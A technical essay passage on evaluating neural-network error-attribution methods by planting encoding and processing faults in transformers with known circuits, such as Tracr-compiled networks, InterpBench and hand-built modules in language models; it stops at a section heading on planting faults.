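# Testing error-attribution methods on neural networks with planted faults

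## What it means to locate a network's error

Error attribution means tracing a neural network's wrong output back to the stage or component where the error arose. A neural network computes its answers with a large set of numbers called weights, which a training procedure adjusts automatically until most of the answers are good. Nobody writes the steps of this computation, so there is no source code to read when an answer is wrong. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, which studies the internal computations of trained networks, have built several methods that return a suspected site. To check whether that site is correct, an experimenter can damage a network on purpose, record where, and compare that location with the one each method returns. The deliberate defect is called a planted fault, and the same network without it is called the healthy twin.

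### From input to output in a transformer

Most of this work concerns the transformer, the architecture behind modern language models. A transformer splits its input into tokens, which can be words, pieces of words, digits or punctuation marks. It then looks up each token in a table called the token embedding, which holds one vector (a list of numbers) for every token in the vocabulary. After that, the network works only with vectors, one for each position in the input. These vectors, updated from layer to layer, are called the residual stream. In *Tracr*, Lindner, Kramár and colleagues (2023) compare the stream to a memory that earlier layers use to pass information to later ones.

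Each layer contains attention heads and a multi-layer perceptron, or MLP. Attention heads move information between positions. A head at the equals sign of "67 + 28 =" computes a weight for every position up to its own, forms a weighted mix of what those positions hold, and adds the mix to the stream at the equals sign. An MLP works on each position separately. It multiplies the vector at that position by a matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function, multiplies by a second matrix, and adds the result back to the vector. After the last layer, a matrix converts the vector at the last position into one score for each token in the vocabulary. The highest-scoring token is normally the output.

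Heads and MLPs only ever add to the stream. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of mechanistic interpretability, write its state after layer $\ell$ as a sum, which looks like this with the normalisation steps left out:

$$h_\ell = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell}\left(\mathrm{Attn}_k + \mathrm{MLP}_k\right)$$

Here $h_0$ is the set of embedding vectors, and each term in the bracket is what that layer's heads or MLP added. Attribution looks feasible because the final vector is a sum of contributions from known components. But the sum also causes much of the difficulty in locating errors. A wrong vector in $h_0$ stays in the sum at every later layer unless some component cancels it, so an error that began in the embedding shows up almost everywhere.

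### Encoding faults and processing faults

Suppose a clerk has to add 67 and 28, which makes 95. If the clerk misreads 67 as 57 and then adds correctly, the total is 85. If the clerk reads both numbers correctly but forgets to carry the one from 7 + 8 = 15, the total is also 85, so the answer alone doesn't show which mistake the clerk made.

The misreading corresponds to an encoding fault, a fault in how the network first represents its input. For example, an embedding table's entry for "6" might hold the vector for "5". The lost carry corresponds to a processing fault, in which a later computation receives a correct representation and gets the wrong result from it. A component is at fault only if its output is wrong for the input it received. An MLP in layer twenty that receives 57 and 28 and returns 85 has worked properly, even if the network's answer is wrong. *Do Reasoning Representations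 Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (2026), a study of how people check a model's written reasoning, makes much the same distinction between an incorrect premise and an incorrect calculation.

### Origin, carrier and repair point

Programmers have long distinguished the place where a failure begins from the places it passes through. In *Causes and Effects in Computer Programs*, the debugging researcher Andreas Zeller calls the mistake in the code a defect, the wrong program state it produces an infection, and the wrong result that somebody observes a failure. Every failure can be traced back through infected states to a defect, but not every infection causes a failure, because a later operation can mask or correct it before anyone sees it. Zeller's chapter *Fixing the Defect* describes how to search for the defect. The programmer starts from the wrong value, lists the earlier values it could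 have come from, and checks each of those for infection. The search ends at an infected value that didn't come from any other infected value.

In a network, the origin of an error is the component that receives correct values and outputs a wrong one. A carrier receives a wrong value, computes correctly, and passes the effect on. When a clerk misreads a 6 and then adds correctly, the reading is the origin and the addition is a carrier. A method that returns the addition mislocates the error, even though the error passed through that step.

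The repair point is the place where a change best removes the error, and it may be neither of these. If a supervisor cannot improve the clerk's eyesight, it may be better to have a colleague check the totals.

In real models, finding the site of an error often does not make it possible to correct the error there. Agarwal, Tariq and Rajbhar (2026), in *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability*, studied natural rather than planted errors, in which five open language models got the arithmetic right but a single sign wrong. When computing a determinant, for example, Qwen-2.5-72B wrote a minus instead of a plus, carried out every later step correctly, and got 323 instead of 83. In all five models, the lead of the written sign over its alternative usually peaked in the last quarter of the layers. The researchers then subtracted from the residual stream one fixed vector tied to the choice between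 plus and minus. On Llama-3.3-70B, this reversed 13 of 14 wrongly written minus signs in held-out calculus problems. On Phi-4, where the sign peaks just as late, it reversed almost none, because about fifteen layers write the sign redundantly. Across ten combinations of model and task, the share of errors reversed ranged from 4% to 93%. Agarwal and colleagues note that Hase and colleagues had earlier found a similar result for edits to a model's weights, where the site picked out by a tracing method did not predict where an edit would succeed.

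So a successful repair is poor evidence of an origin, and a failed repair is poor evidence against one.

### What the methods return

**Activation patching** is the most direct of the methods under test. The experimenter runs the network twice, copies the value that one component produced in the first run into the second, lets the rest of the computation proceed, and measures how far the output moves. Barez and colleagues define the effect of a set of components $S$ on an input $x$ as

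$$s_S(x) = M(f(x)) - M(f(x_{[S \leftarrow \tilde h_S]}))$$

where $f$ is the network, $\tilde h_S$ is the value copied in, and $M$ is some measure of the output, often the score of the right answer minus the score of a wrong one. With a planted fault, the obvious experiment copies values from the healthy twin into the faulty network. If the right answer returns, the error passes through that component. The same is true of every carrier that the whole error passes through. For the result to count as a location, the experimenter must also show that the component's inputs were already correct, so that healthy values copied in any earlier would have changed nothing.

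**Gradient-based attribution** to components approximates patching with less computation. Patching needs a separate run for each component, and a large model has many. A gradient is the rate at which the output would change if an internal value changed slightly. Attribution patching estimates the effect of a real patch by multiplying that rate by the difference between the values in the two runs. Edge attribution patching, a version that scores the connections between components, gets every score from two forward passes and one backward pass through the network. The estimate assumes that the output changes linearly with the internal value, and it can be wrong where the change is not linear. The result is a ranking of components or connections. The ranking identifies a location only if the number of top entries that count is fixed beforehand, and that location is correct only if the origin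 ranks above its carriers.

**Saliency maps** use gradients with respect to the input to show how sensitive a network's output is to each pixel in an image classifier or each token in a language model. Barez and colleagues point out that such maps show which inputs matter to a prediction but not how the network uses them. This seriously limits their use for locating errors. The clerk's total depends on the 6 whether the clerk misread it or forgot the carry, so a map could highlight the 6 in both cases. To locate an encoding fault, a map would have to rank the damaged token above tokens that merely matter to the answer. It could count as evidence of a processing fault only if its pattern changed recognisably when the fault moved to a later layer. Adebayo and colleagues found in 2018 that some maps barely change when the weights do, so those maps cannot reveal a fault in the weights.

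A **probe** is a small classifier, often a logistic regression, that researchers train to predict some property, such as the tens digit of the first number, from the vectors at one point in the network. To locate a fault, a probe would have to show that the correct digit is readable at every layer before the fault's origin and missing or false from there on. Even then, a property can be readable at a layer that doesn't use it, so Barez and colleagues treat probe results as hypotheses that still need to be tested by an intervention. The result also depends on which network supplies the probe's training data. If someone swaps the embeddings of "5" and "6", a probe trained on the damaged network will learn the swapped code and score perfectly, but a probe trained on the healthy twin would expose the swap.

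### Why natural errors have no answer key

All of these requirements assume that somebody knows where the error originated, which nobody does for a natural error. Lindner and colleagues make the more general point that it is often unclear whether an interpretation has succeeded, because the programs that transformers learn are unknown.

The sign errors show how difficult it can be to locate an error. In Qwen-2.5-72B, Agarwal and colleagues found two late layers, 75 and 78, that push towards a minus whatever the correct sign is, even in solutions that end up correct. Layer 77 counteracts this push, most strongly when the model goes on to write a plus. The model errs when nothing offsets the push towards minus. The measurements are consistent with locating the error either in layers 75 and 78 or in layer 77, which did not offset them.

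The error may also have begun earlier. The researchers reject this possibility because they think an inherited error would be visible in the middle of the network, and they saw nothing there. But they looked with the logit lens, which decodes the residual stream at each layer straight into scores for output tokens. A miscounted column would lead to a wrong sign further on, but it might not look like a plus or a minus at that stage. Their reading may well be right, but no record of the true program exists to compare it with.

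Written reasoning is easier to inspect than vectors, but even there the reference answer for where an error lies can be uncertain. In *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (2026), three Claude models supplied the reference answer for where each chain of reasoning first went wrong. They agreed unanimously in 68% of cases and came within two steps of one another in 86%. Since all three come from the same developer, some of that agreement may reflect shared habits. *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* used inserted errors because natural ones were hard to control. The researchers made 42 versions of correct solutions to nine problems, inserted one error into each, and checked every version by hand.

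### Fault seeding in software

In *The Psychology of Computer Programming* (1970), Gerald Weinberg proposed planting errors for programmers to find. He borrowed the idea from radar surveillance, where artificial aircraft on the screen kept operators alert and gave a measure of how many real ones they would catch. He conceded that a real bug is harder to imitate than a real aircraft.

In 1972, Harlan Mills turned the practice of seeding errors into a way to estimate how many original errors a program contains. The US National Bureau of Standards gives his formula in its Special Publication 500-75 on software testing. If testers find $K$ of the $S$ seeded errors, along with $I$ original ones, the program started with an estimated $E = IS/K$ original errors. For example, finding 16 of 20 seeded errors and 8 original ones gives an estimate of 10, which leaves two undiscovered. The estimate is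 valid only if seeded and original errors are equally easy to find.

Mutation analysis, which DeMillo, Lipton and Sayward published in 1978, grades a set of tests by seeding faults in a program. A tool makes many copies of the program, each with one small change, such as < turned into <=, and the tests should distinguish every changed copy from the original. The method relies on two hypotheses. The first is that competent programmers write programs that are either correct or "close" to correct, as Budd, DeMillo and colleagues put it in *Theoretical and Empirical Studies on Using Program Mutation*. The second, called the coupling effect, is that tests which catch small faults will also catch complicated ones. *Fault-Based Testing* (2007), a textbook chapter, says that every conclusion from the method depends on how well the seeded faults model real ones.

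Mutation analysis measures whether tests detect a fault. Software fault localisation aims to find where the fault is, which is much closer to error attribution. The survey *Spectrum-based Software Fault Localization* (2016) reports that this field also uses both seeded and real faults. Its methods score statements, branches or functions by how likely each is to be faulty, and when the fault is seeded, researchers already know which one is faulty.

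Planting a fault in a network is easy. The software described in *Not All Errors Are Equal* (2026), built to study how hardware faults spread through language models, can flip a bit in a weight or internal value in any submodule, layer or block the user selects. The hypotheses that justify using planted faults in software testing are harder to apply to networks. No competent programmer wrote the weights, and a network with a natural error may be more than one small change away from a correct one.

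### Recovering a circuit and recovering a fault

Experimenters can test a method in two different ways on a network whose internal workings they know. In circuit recovery, the network is undamaged and the experimenter knows its circuit, the subset of components and connections that carries out a given task. A method passes if it identifies that subset. The compiled transformers of Lindner and colleagues are suitable for this test, as is InterpBench, a collection of small trained transformers with known circuits. In fault recovery, the experimenter has damaged the network at a recorded site, and a method passes if it identifies that site.

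Success at recovering circuits is weak evidence that a method can locate faults, because a circuit includes every component that takes part in a computation, faulty or not. Suppose a network adds numbers using six components in sequence, and the fourth is faulty. A method that returns all six has recovered the circuit perfectly but hasn't identified the faulty component. Patching may not identify it either. The fifth and sixth components pass the error along, so replacing either one's output with the correct value may restore the right answer as fully as patching the fourth.

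The fault may also sit outside the healthy circuit. If a head that contributes nothing to a task is damaged, it can start adding a harmful vector to the residual stream, and a search confined to the healthy circuit will miss it. Circuits found in practice are also incomplete. Barez and colleagues estimate that a circuit typically accounts for 60 to 80% of the variance in the behaviour it is meant to explain.

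The comparison values used in patching can come from another input or another network. Circuit searches usually patch between two inputs to the same network, such as a sum that needs a carry and one that does not. If the network has a fault that acts on every input, both runs are faulty, and copying a value from one to the other replaces one faulty value with another. An experimenter who planted the fault can copy from the healthy twin instead. A natural error comes with no such twin, so a method that can find planted faults only by using the twin has not yet been shown to work on natural errors.

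## Choosing a network whose workings are known

An experimenter who changes a weight in a pretrained language model knows where the damage is but not what the weight was for. They can't tell whether the change damaged a representation or a calculation, what value should have been there instead, or whether the task used that part of the network at all.

A better starting point is a network for which we know what every component should compute. Some come from a compiler that turns a written program into weights. Others come from a training procedure that constrains a network to implement a chosen program, and since 2025 researchers have also put known programs inside full-size language models. Each network comes with a description of how its circuit should work without faults, so the experimenter still has to add the faults. Almost all the published checks test how accurate that description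 is.

### RASP, a language for transformer computations

RASP, short for Restricted Access Sequence Processing, is a small programming language that Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav introduced in 2021 to describe what transformers can compute. Its variables are sequences with one value per position. The two built-in variables, `tokens` and `indices`, hold the input tokens and their positions. For the input "hello", they are [h, e, l, l, o] and [0, 1, 2, 3, 4].

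An elementwise map applies a function to each position separately, as an MLP does. For example, multiplying `indices` by three gives [0, 3, 6, 9, 12].

Two operations, `select` and `aggregate`, together move information between positions, as an attention head does. `select` compares two sequences with a yes-or-no test and returns a grid of ones and zeros, in which each row marks the positions that one position draws on. `aggregate` takes another sequence and averages the marked values in each row. In an example from Lindner and colleagues, the rows [1, 0, 0], [0, 0, 0] and [1, 1, 0] and the values [10, 20, 30] give [10, 0, 15], because the first position copies the 10, the second has nothing to average, and the third averages 10 and 20.

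A three-line program called `frac_prevs` uses all of this to compute, at each position, the fraction of tokens so far that equal "x":

```
is_x = (tokens == "x")
prevs = select(indices, indices, <=)
frac_prevs = aggregate(prevs, is_x)
```

For the input "x a c x", the first line gives [1, 0, 0, 1]. For each position, the second line marks that position and all earlier ones. The third line averages the ones and zeros over the marked positions, which gives [1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2].

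### From program to weights

Tracr, the compiler that Lindner and colleagues built, turns such a program into a transformer in six steps.

1. It traces the program into a graph of operations. Here `is_x` depends on `tokens`, and `frac_prevs` depends on `is_x` and `indices`.
2. It works out which values each variable can take. The list is finite because the vocabulary and the input length are, though it may include values that never occur.
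3. It translates each operation separately, using a library of hand-built parts. An elementwise map becomes an MLP, and a `select` with its `aggregate` becomes an attention head.
4. It assigns the parts to layers so that each one comes after whatever it depends on.
5. It gives every variable its own directions in the residual stream, at right angles to all the others and reserved for that variable throughout the network.
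6. It writes out the weight matrices.

For `frac_prevs`, the result is a two-layer transformer with a 14-dimensional residual stream. We call this network the counting example. Twelve of its dimensions hold the input embeddings, including a constant 1 and a marker for the beginning of the sequence. The other two hold `is_x` and `frac_prevs`. Each layer has an attention block followed by an MLP, but the program needs an MLP first, so the first attention block does nothing. The first MLP writes `is_x`, the second attention block writes `frac_prevs`, and the second MLP does nothing. The output is the number in the `frac_prevs` dimension.

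The attention head can only approximate a yes-or-no selection, because its weights are never exactly zero. Tracr gives each selected position a score of 1, the start marker a score of 1/2 and every other position 0, then multiplies all the scores by 100. A softmax raises $e$ to each score and divides each result by the total. At the "a" in "x a c x", the first two tokens get weights of almost exactly 1/2 each, while the start marker gets about $e^{-50}/2$, which is negligible. The marker matters only when a program selects nothing, when it gets almost all the weight because the weights must sum to 1.

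This layout suits a test of error attribution because its stages are easy to tell apart. The embedding table determines whether an "x" enters the stream as an "x", so anything wrong there is an encoding fault. The first MLP and the second attention block do the processing, and the correct output of each is easy to work out by hand for any input. The two idle blocks are also useful, because a method that identifies one of them as the source when the damage is elsewhere has clearly mislocated the error.

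### What the compiler guarantees, and what it leaves out

When compilation succeeds, Tracr's labels give the exact direction that holds each variable and the component that computes it, with no interpretation needed. But Tracr converts some programs into weights that don't match them, so Thurnherr and Scheurer (2024), in *TracrBench*, ran every program through a validator. An experimenter should confirm that the compiled network agrees with its program before planting a fault, because a compiler error could otherwise be mistaken for part of that fault.

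The main objection to compiled networks is that they look nothing like trained ones. Most of their weights and activations are zero. Each variable has its own axis, so a person can read the computation from the residual stream without an interpretability method. Lindner and colleagues suggest rotating the axes to hide the computation, but the variables would still lie at right angles, whereas trained networks are thought to pack many features into shared directions (superposition). Tracr also leaves out layer normalisation, the rescaling step that most transformers apply before each block. And RASP cannot express components, common in language models, that make some next tokens more probable and others less so.

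In *INTERPBENCH*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) measured part of this gap on the `frac_prevs` task. They compared the distribution of weights in a Tracr network with that in a network of the same size trained normally on the task. The KL divergence between the two distributions, which is zero when they are identical, was 6.87.

Researchers disagree about how much this matters for testing. Thurnherr and Scheurer argue that a method able to interpret trained transformers should also be able to interpret compiled ones, so failure on a compiled network counts against it. Lindner and colleagues also treat these tests as a minimum bar, but allow that a method might depend on some feature of real networks that compiled ones lack. Their caution seems right for gradient-based methods, because when scores are multiplied by 100, the gradient is practically zero for any position the head leaves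 out, however much including it would change the answer.

**Compression** is one way to make a Tracr network more realistic. Lindner and colleagues trained a single matrix $W$ that squeezes the residual stream from $D$ dimensions into a smaller number $d$. Every component writes to the stream through $W$ and reads from it through the transpose of $W$, and all the other weights stay frozen. The training minimises

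$$\mathbb{E}_x\left[\mathrm{loss}\big(f(x), \hat f_W(x)\big) + \sum_i \big(h_i(x) - \hat h_{W,i}(x)\big)^2\right]$$

where $f$ and $\hat f_W$ are the outputs of the original and compressed networks, and $h_i$ and $\hat h_{W,i}$ are their values at layer $i$. The first term keeps the answers right, and the second is meant to keep the computation the same.

The counting example shrank from 14 dimensions to 6 with almost no loss in performance. In an 8-dimensional version, `is_x` and `frac_prevs` mostly kept separate directions, while the positions shared directions. The embeddings of "a", "b" and "c" disappeared because the task only requires telling "x" from everything else.

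Compression worked less well on a second program, which sorts numbers. The compressed network sorted almost perfectly, but its layer outputs had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.8 with the originals, where 1 means the same direction. The original network stored each number's target position as a category, with one dimension per position, while the compressed one seems to have stored it as a single quantity. Lindner and colleagues conclude that the compiler's labels are then no longer an exact ground truth, which makes the compressed network a poor choice for tests that need an answer key. Gupta and colleagues add that compression leaves the structure unchanged, so components that were entirely zero remain in the network.

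### TracrBench

One compiled network is enough to illustrate a method but not to evaluate it, and RASP programs are slow to write. TracrBench supplies 121 such programs and their compiled transformers. Thurnherr and Scheurer asked a version of GPT-4 to write all 121, got 49 correct programs, and wrote the rest by hand.

They then set aside 20 programs as examples for the prompt and used the other 101 to test several language models. A model's program passed only if it ran without errors, gave the right output on 1,000 inputs, satisfied Tracr's validator, and compiled into a transformer that also gave the right output on those inputs. GPT-4-turbo solved 57 of the 101 tasks (56%) with five attempts at each, while in Python it solved 96% of the same tasks.

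Most of the programs contain 3 to 10 RASP operations, and the longest has 43. The largest transformer has 2.7 million parameters. Thurnherr and Scheurer recommend using the collection to test methods but not to develop them, because it is small and a method tuned on it might come to depend on the peculiarities of compiled weights.

Some language models can now write a network's weights directly, without a compiler. In *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (2026), frontier models received a game's description and source code and wrote the weights of a network to play it. The network that OpenAI's Astra wrote for Breakout has 20,486 weights, of which only 815 are non-zero, and it uses 6 of its 32 first-layer units. It is about as sparse as a Tracr network but lacks Tracr's labels, so its answer key would have to come from Astra's design notes or from someone's later analysis,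 either of which could be wrong.

### Training a network to follow a known program

Interchange intervention training (IIT), which Geiger and colleagues introduced in 2022, is another way to get a network with a known circuit. It starts with a high-level model $\mathcal{M}^H$, such as a compiled transformer, and an ordinary network $\mathcal{M}^L$ to be trained. The experimenter decides in advance which components of the network should represent each high-level variable $V^H$, and writes this assignment as $\Pi(V^H)$. Components assigned to a variable are called aligned.

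Training relies on interchange interventions, which are activation patches from one input to another. Gupta and colleagues write $\mathrm{IntInv}(\mathcal{M}, b, s, V)$ for the output of a model $\mathcal{M}$ on a base input $b$ with the value of variable $V$ patched in from a source input $s$. IIT applies the same swap to both models and penalises any difference between the results:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{IIT}} = \sum_{b,s} \mathrm{Loss}\Big(\mathrm{IntInv}(\mathcal{M}^H, b, s, V^H),\ \mathrm{IntInv}(\mathcal{M}^L, b, s, \Pi(V^H))\Big)$$

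In the counting example, suppose the base is "a a" and the source is "x a". The program outputs [0, 0] on the base alone, and [1, 1/2] when `is_x` is copied from the source. A network in training must also return [1, 1/2] when the output of the MLP aligned with `is_x` is copied from the source. If the network matches the program in this way for all pairs of inputs, the MLP carries the information that `is_x` carries in the program.

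But IIT never swaps the components that have no assignment, and those can still affect the output. Gupta and colleagues illustrate this with a network that should compute $3x + 2$ using three components, only one of which has an assignment. Suppose the assigned component computes $3x + 2$ correctly, the second adds $x$, and the third subtracts $x$. The output is always correct, and swapping the assigned component always has the expected result, so the loss is zero. Yet damaging the second component makes the output wrong, even though the answer key lists that component as idle. A test of error attribution would therefore penalize a method for correctly identifying the damaged component.

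Strict interchange intervention training, or SIIT, closes this gap by also swapping the unaligned components and penalising any change in the output. Gupta and colleagues call the extra term the strictness loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{SIIT}} = \sum_{b,s} \mathrm{Loss}\Big(y_b,\ \mathrm{IntInv}(\mathcal{M}^L, b, s, V^L)\Big)$$

Here $y_b$ is the correct output for the base input and $V^L$ is an unaligned component. In the example above, replacing the second component's $x$ with a value from another input would give a wrong answer, which this term penalises. A third term, the behaviour loss, penalises wrong answers when there is no intervention.

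### InterpBench

Gupta and colleagues used SIIT to train the 86 networks of InterpBench. Of these, 85 follow Tracr programs, 26 written by GPT-4 and 59 taken from TracrBench. The last follows a simplified version of a circuit that other researchers found in the language model GPT-2. That circuit performs indirect object identification. For example, if a sentence mentions Mary and John and then starts to say that John gave somebody a drink, the circuit supplies "Mary" as the recipient.

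The networks have up to four attention heads per layer, while the Tracr originals usually have one or two. This leaves room for heads outside the circuit. Each part of the program stays in its original layer, but the choice of head within that layer is random. Training each network took one to eight hours on a single graphics card.

Gupta and colleagues evaluated 16 of the program-based networks in detail, along with the one for indirect objects. They trained the 16 until two measures reached 100% on validation data. The first is how often the network and the program agree after a swap of aligned components. The second is how often the output stays the same after a swap of unaligned components. The remaining 69 networks came later, from a revised procedure that swaps random groups of unaligned components at once, which stops one unaligned component from acting as a backup for another. These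 networks score from about 99.6% to 100% on the two measures.

**Node effects** give a more detailed check. A component's node effect is the share of base and source pairs for which swapping that component makes the output wrong. Outside the circuit, the effects were zero or nearly zero in all 16 networks, with the highest, 0.09, in the network for `frac_prevs`. With the strictness loss switched off, several components outside the circuit had much larger effects.

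Most components inside the circuit had an effect of 1, but in the network that copies its input, one circuit component had no effect. A fault planted there might never produce a wrong answer, so an experimenter should look up a component's effect before planting a fault in it.

The results were worse when Gupta and colleagues used zero ablation, which replaces a component's value with zeros. In a network that compares the fractions of opening and closing brackets, zeroing changed at least 75% of the outputs for half the components outside the circuit. This can happen because the strictness loss only requires that an unaligned component make no difference when its value comes from another input. A component that always adds the same vector meets that condition, even if the rest of the network depends on the vector and fails when zeroing removes it. Gupta and colleagues grant that their circuits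 may not be "entirely true", but point out that researchers widely regard zero ablation as unreliable.

This is a practical concern for planted faults because damaging a weight, unlike swapping between two normal inputs, can push a component to values that never came up in training. The strictness loss does not guarantee how the network behaves at those values.

The `frac_prevs` network has a further weakness. When Gupta and colleagues replaced all the components outside its circuit with their average values at the same time, practically none of the outputs stayed within 0.05 of the original, and 84.1% stayed within 0.25. These errors are large because the output is a fraction between 0 and 1. They attribute such drops to the severity of replacing so many components at once. Alternatively, the unaligned components may each vary a little, and the variations may add up. The safer choice may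 be InterpBench's network for the same program on longer inputs (case 39), which was trained with the revised procedure.

InterpBench's networks are far more realistic than Tracr's. For `frac_prevs`, the KL divergence of the network's weights from those of an ordinarily trained network was 0.16, compared with 6.87 for Tracr. Gupta and colleagues also ran ACDC, an automatic method that prunes a network's connections to find a circuit, and recorded how accuracy fell as it pruned more. Across five tasks, the accuracy of the SIIT networks had a correlation of 0.80 with that of ordinary networks, compared with 0.57 for the Tracr networks. However, the ordinary networks were just as small and learned the same single task, so these results don't establish that InterpBench's networks resemble a language model.

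The circuits are also very small. Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, labelled the role of every component in 84 of them and counted 163 components, an average of 1.94 per circuit. If a tester plants faults only inside the circuit and a method returns only circuit components, a guess will often be right. A fair test on InterpBench has to include sites outside the circuit or use the few larger networks, whose circuits have up to 10 components.

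The answer key also covers only whole attention heads and whole MLPs. SIIT does not constrain how a head divides its work between choosing positions and copying information from them. If an experimenter damages only the part of a head that chooses positions, the key can confirm that a method found the right head, but not that it found the right part of the head.

In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) converted ten InterpBench circuits into sets of connections. They found that copying only the listed connections could leave out some of the original components' contributions, so they instead kept every outgoing connection from each circuit component. When all other connections carried values from different inputs, these circuits gave the full network's answer in 97.33% to 100% of cases.

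Strict training does not work for every program either. In *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?*, Tan, Maynard and colleagues (2026) tried to extend InterpBench with 30 more TracrBench programs, but only 8 of the resulting networks passed their check. The networks available for testing are therefore the ones whose programs were easy enough to impose by training, and methods may look better on them than on harder cases.

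A more basic doubt is whether trained transformers compute anything like a RASP program. There is some evidence that they do. In *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026) started from trained weights and often recovered simple RASP programs from small transformers that could handle inputs longer than those in training. But these networks had also learned algorithmic and formal-language tasks, for which a short program exists.

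### Known programs inside language models

InterpBench networks each perform one small task, while a language model performs many. In *Tracr-Injection*, Vergara-Browne and Soto (2025) tried to combine the two by training GPT-2-large to reproduce the internal values of a compiled network. Their loss has three equally weighted terms. The first rewards correct answers, the second keeps the model close to its original behaviour on ordinary text, and the third penalises differences, at each layer, between a linear map of the model's residual stream and the compiled network's stream.

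One of their three programs counts the "x"s in a string of letters, much like the counting example. The trained model counted correctly in 99.2% of tests, and the program's variables could be decoded from its residual stream. Adding noise to the directions that hold those variables hurt performance much more than adding noise elsewhere, so the model does use them.

It does not follow the program faithfully, though. Accuracy fell to 21.9% on strings that contained only "x", which a program that counts "x"s should handle easily, and to 2.8% on strings three times as long. Another program, which checks whether brackets balance, did much better, with at least 96.6% accuracy on every such test. The quality of the answer key may therefore vary between programs with this method, and nothing prevents the rest of GPT-2 from contributing to the task.

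Two projects from November 2026 avoid this problem by writing the circuit into the weights directly. In *Don't Train It, Write It*, Rivadeneira Quintero (2026) had an AI agent add attention heads and MLP neurons to two small language models, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct and Gemma-3-1B-it. A gate multiplies the output of nearly every added group and is exactly zero unless the prompt has the right form. One module multiplies numbers of up to 20 digits and uses 100 added heads and 6,252 added neurons in the first 12 of Qwen's 28 layers. The model's predictions did not change at all on about a million tokens of unrelated text.

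When a network serves as an answer key, record-keeping matters as much as performance. An independent audit traced every weight in 55 of these modules back to the code that computed it, and found the original weights unchanged in 54 of them. Six modules for different reasoning tasks also ran side by side in one model without interfering. Gupta and colleagues had listed networks that each contain many circuits as a next step for their benchmark. The six-module model comes close to that, although each added head still belongs to a single module.

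The modules that add numbers contain an unplanned error with a documented cause. When the two digits in a column sum to 9, a carry from the right passes through to the next column. The modules can follow a carry through only a limited number of these columns, and a run of 5 to 8, depending on the module, can make them fail. Random test problems hardly ever contain a run that long, so the modules scored 100%. An experimenter could construct problems with such runs and see whether a method traces the wrong sums to the carry mechanism.

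*A CPU Inside an LLM* (Sah, 2026) describes a compiler that does similar work without an agent. Tracr cannot target modern language models because it assumes that nothing rescales the residual stream. In these models, normalisation multiplies the stream by a factor that can vary more than 250-fold from token to token. Sah's circuits store a fixed reference value next to each number. Normalisation multiplies both by the same factor, so dividing one by the other recovers the number. On six-digit addition, subtraction and multiplication, the circuits reached 99.17% accuracy in IBM's Granite 4.2 3B and 100% in Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 4B.

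Sah and Rivadeneira Quintero both set out to add abilities to language models, not to test attribution methods, and their networks have drawbacks as test cases. Only the circuit is hand-built. Sah's compiler widens the residual stream and places the circuit in the new dimensions, so a method might find it by its unusual position rather than by what it computes. The host model's own layers also keep running, and nobody knows exactly how they work.

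For a first test of a method, an exact answer key matters more than realism, because if the method's answer on the counting example differs from the key, the method must be wrong. The experimenter can then repeat the test on InterpBench's trained network for the same program. If the method succeeds on the counting example but fails on the trained network, the program cannot be the reason.

| Network | What the experimenter knows | Where the key is weak | Resemblance to real models |
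|---|---|---|---|
| Tracr (Lindner and colleagues) | Every variable and every component | Some programs compile incorrectly | Low: mostly zero weights, separate directions for each variable, no normalisation |
| Compressed Tracr (Lindner and colleagues) | The program and its layers | Variables can change their encoding | Low: shared directions, but idle parts stay at zero |
| InterpBench (Gupta and colleagues) | Which heads and MLPs form the circuit | Outside components matter under zero ablation; nothing known within a head | Medium: realistic weights, but one small task per network |
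| Tracr-Injection (Vergara-Browne and Soto) | Directions that hold the program's variables | The model departs from the program on unusual inputs | High: GPT-2-large with trained weights throughout |
| Agent-written modules (Rivadeneira Quintero) | The origin of every added weight | The host model's own computation is unknown | Mixed: hand-built circuit in a trained language model |
| Compiled arithmetic (Sah) | Every added weight | The host model's own computation is unknown | Mixed: hand-built circuit in dimensions of its own |

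## Planting a fault and confirming where it sits

The counting example is small enough to damage by hand. Its first MLP marks each "x" with a 1 in `is_x`, and its one working attention head averages the marks so far. On the input "x a x b" the marks are 1, 0, 1, 0, so the outputs are 1, 1/2, 2/3, 1/2.

### Two faults with the same symptoms

To plant an encoding fault, the experimenter copies the embedding table's row for "x" over its row for "a". Every "a" now enters the network as an "x". The MLP marks the second position, which is correct for the vector it received. The head averages 1, 1, 1, 0, so the outputs become 1, 1, 1, 3/4.

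To plant a processing fault, the experimenter starts again from the healthy network and leaves the embedding table unchanged. The MLP works as a lookup table from tokens to marks, and the experimenter changes its entry for "a" from 0 to 1. The network still embeds "a" correctly, but the MLP now marks it, and the outputs are again 1, 1, 1, 3/4.

| On the input "x a x b" | Healthy twin | Encoding fault | Processing fault |
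|---|---|---|---|
| Token stored at the second position | a | x | a |
| `is_x` after the first MLP | 1, 0, 1, 0 | 1, 1, 1, 0 | 1, 1, 1, 0 |
| Output | 1, 1/2, 2/3, 1/2 | 1, 1, 1, 3/4 | 1, 1, 1, 3/4 |

The two damaged networks give the same output for every possible input, because in both of them an "a" gets the mark 1, every other token keeps its usual mark, and the head uses only marks and positions. A method that uses only inputs and outputs therefore can't tell them apart. It has to return the same site for both, so it must be wrong about at least one.

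The faults differ in where someone could repair them. In the network with the encoding fault, "a" and "x" have identical vectors, so no change to the MLP can separate them. The experimenter can repair the processing fault either by resetting the lookup entry or by overwriting the row for "a" with the row for "b", which the MLP doesn't mark. The second repair restores every output by changing a correct embedding table and leaves the MLP broken.

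No published study appears to have planted a matched pair like this in a compiled network. The closest is RaspBugs, a collection that *Gradient-Based Program Repair* (2025) introduced to test a repair technique. It contains 1,466 faulty RASP programs, made by applying 15 kinds of mutation to six reference programs, along with the transformers that Tracr compiles from them. One of these programs should select only tokens equal to a given token but also selects greater ones. The collection includes a mutant only if the program compiles, runs and gets at least one input wrong, and the compiled network fails on the same inputs. The last condition rules out mutants whose fault disappears in compilation. But a RASP program begins with its tokens already in place, so mutating the program should produce only processing faults.

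### Ways to plant a fault

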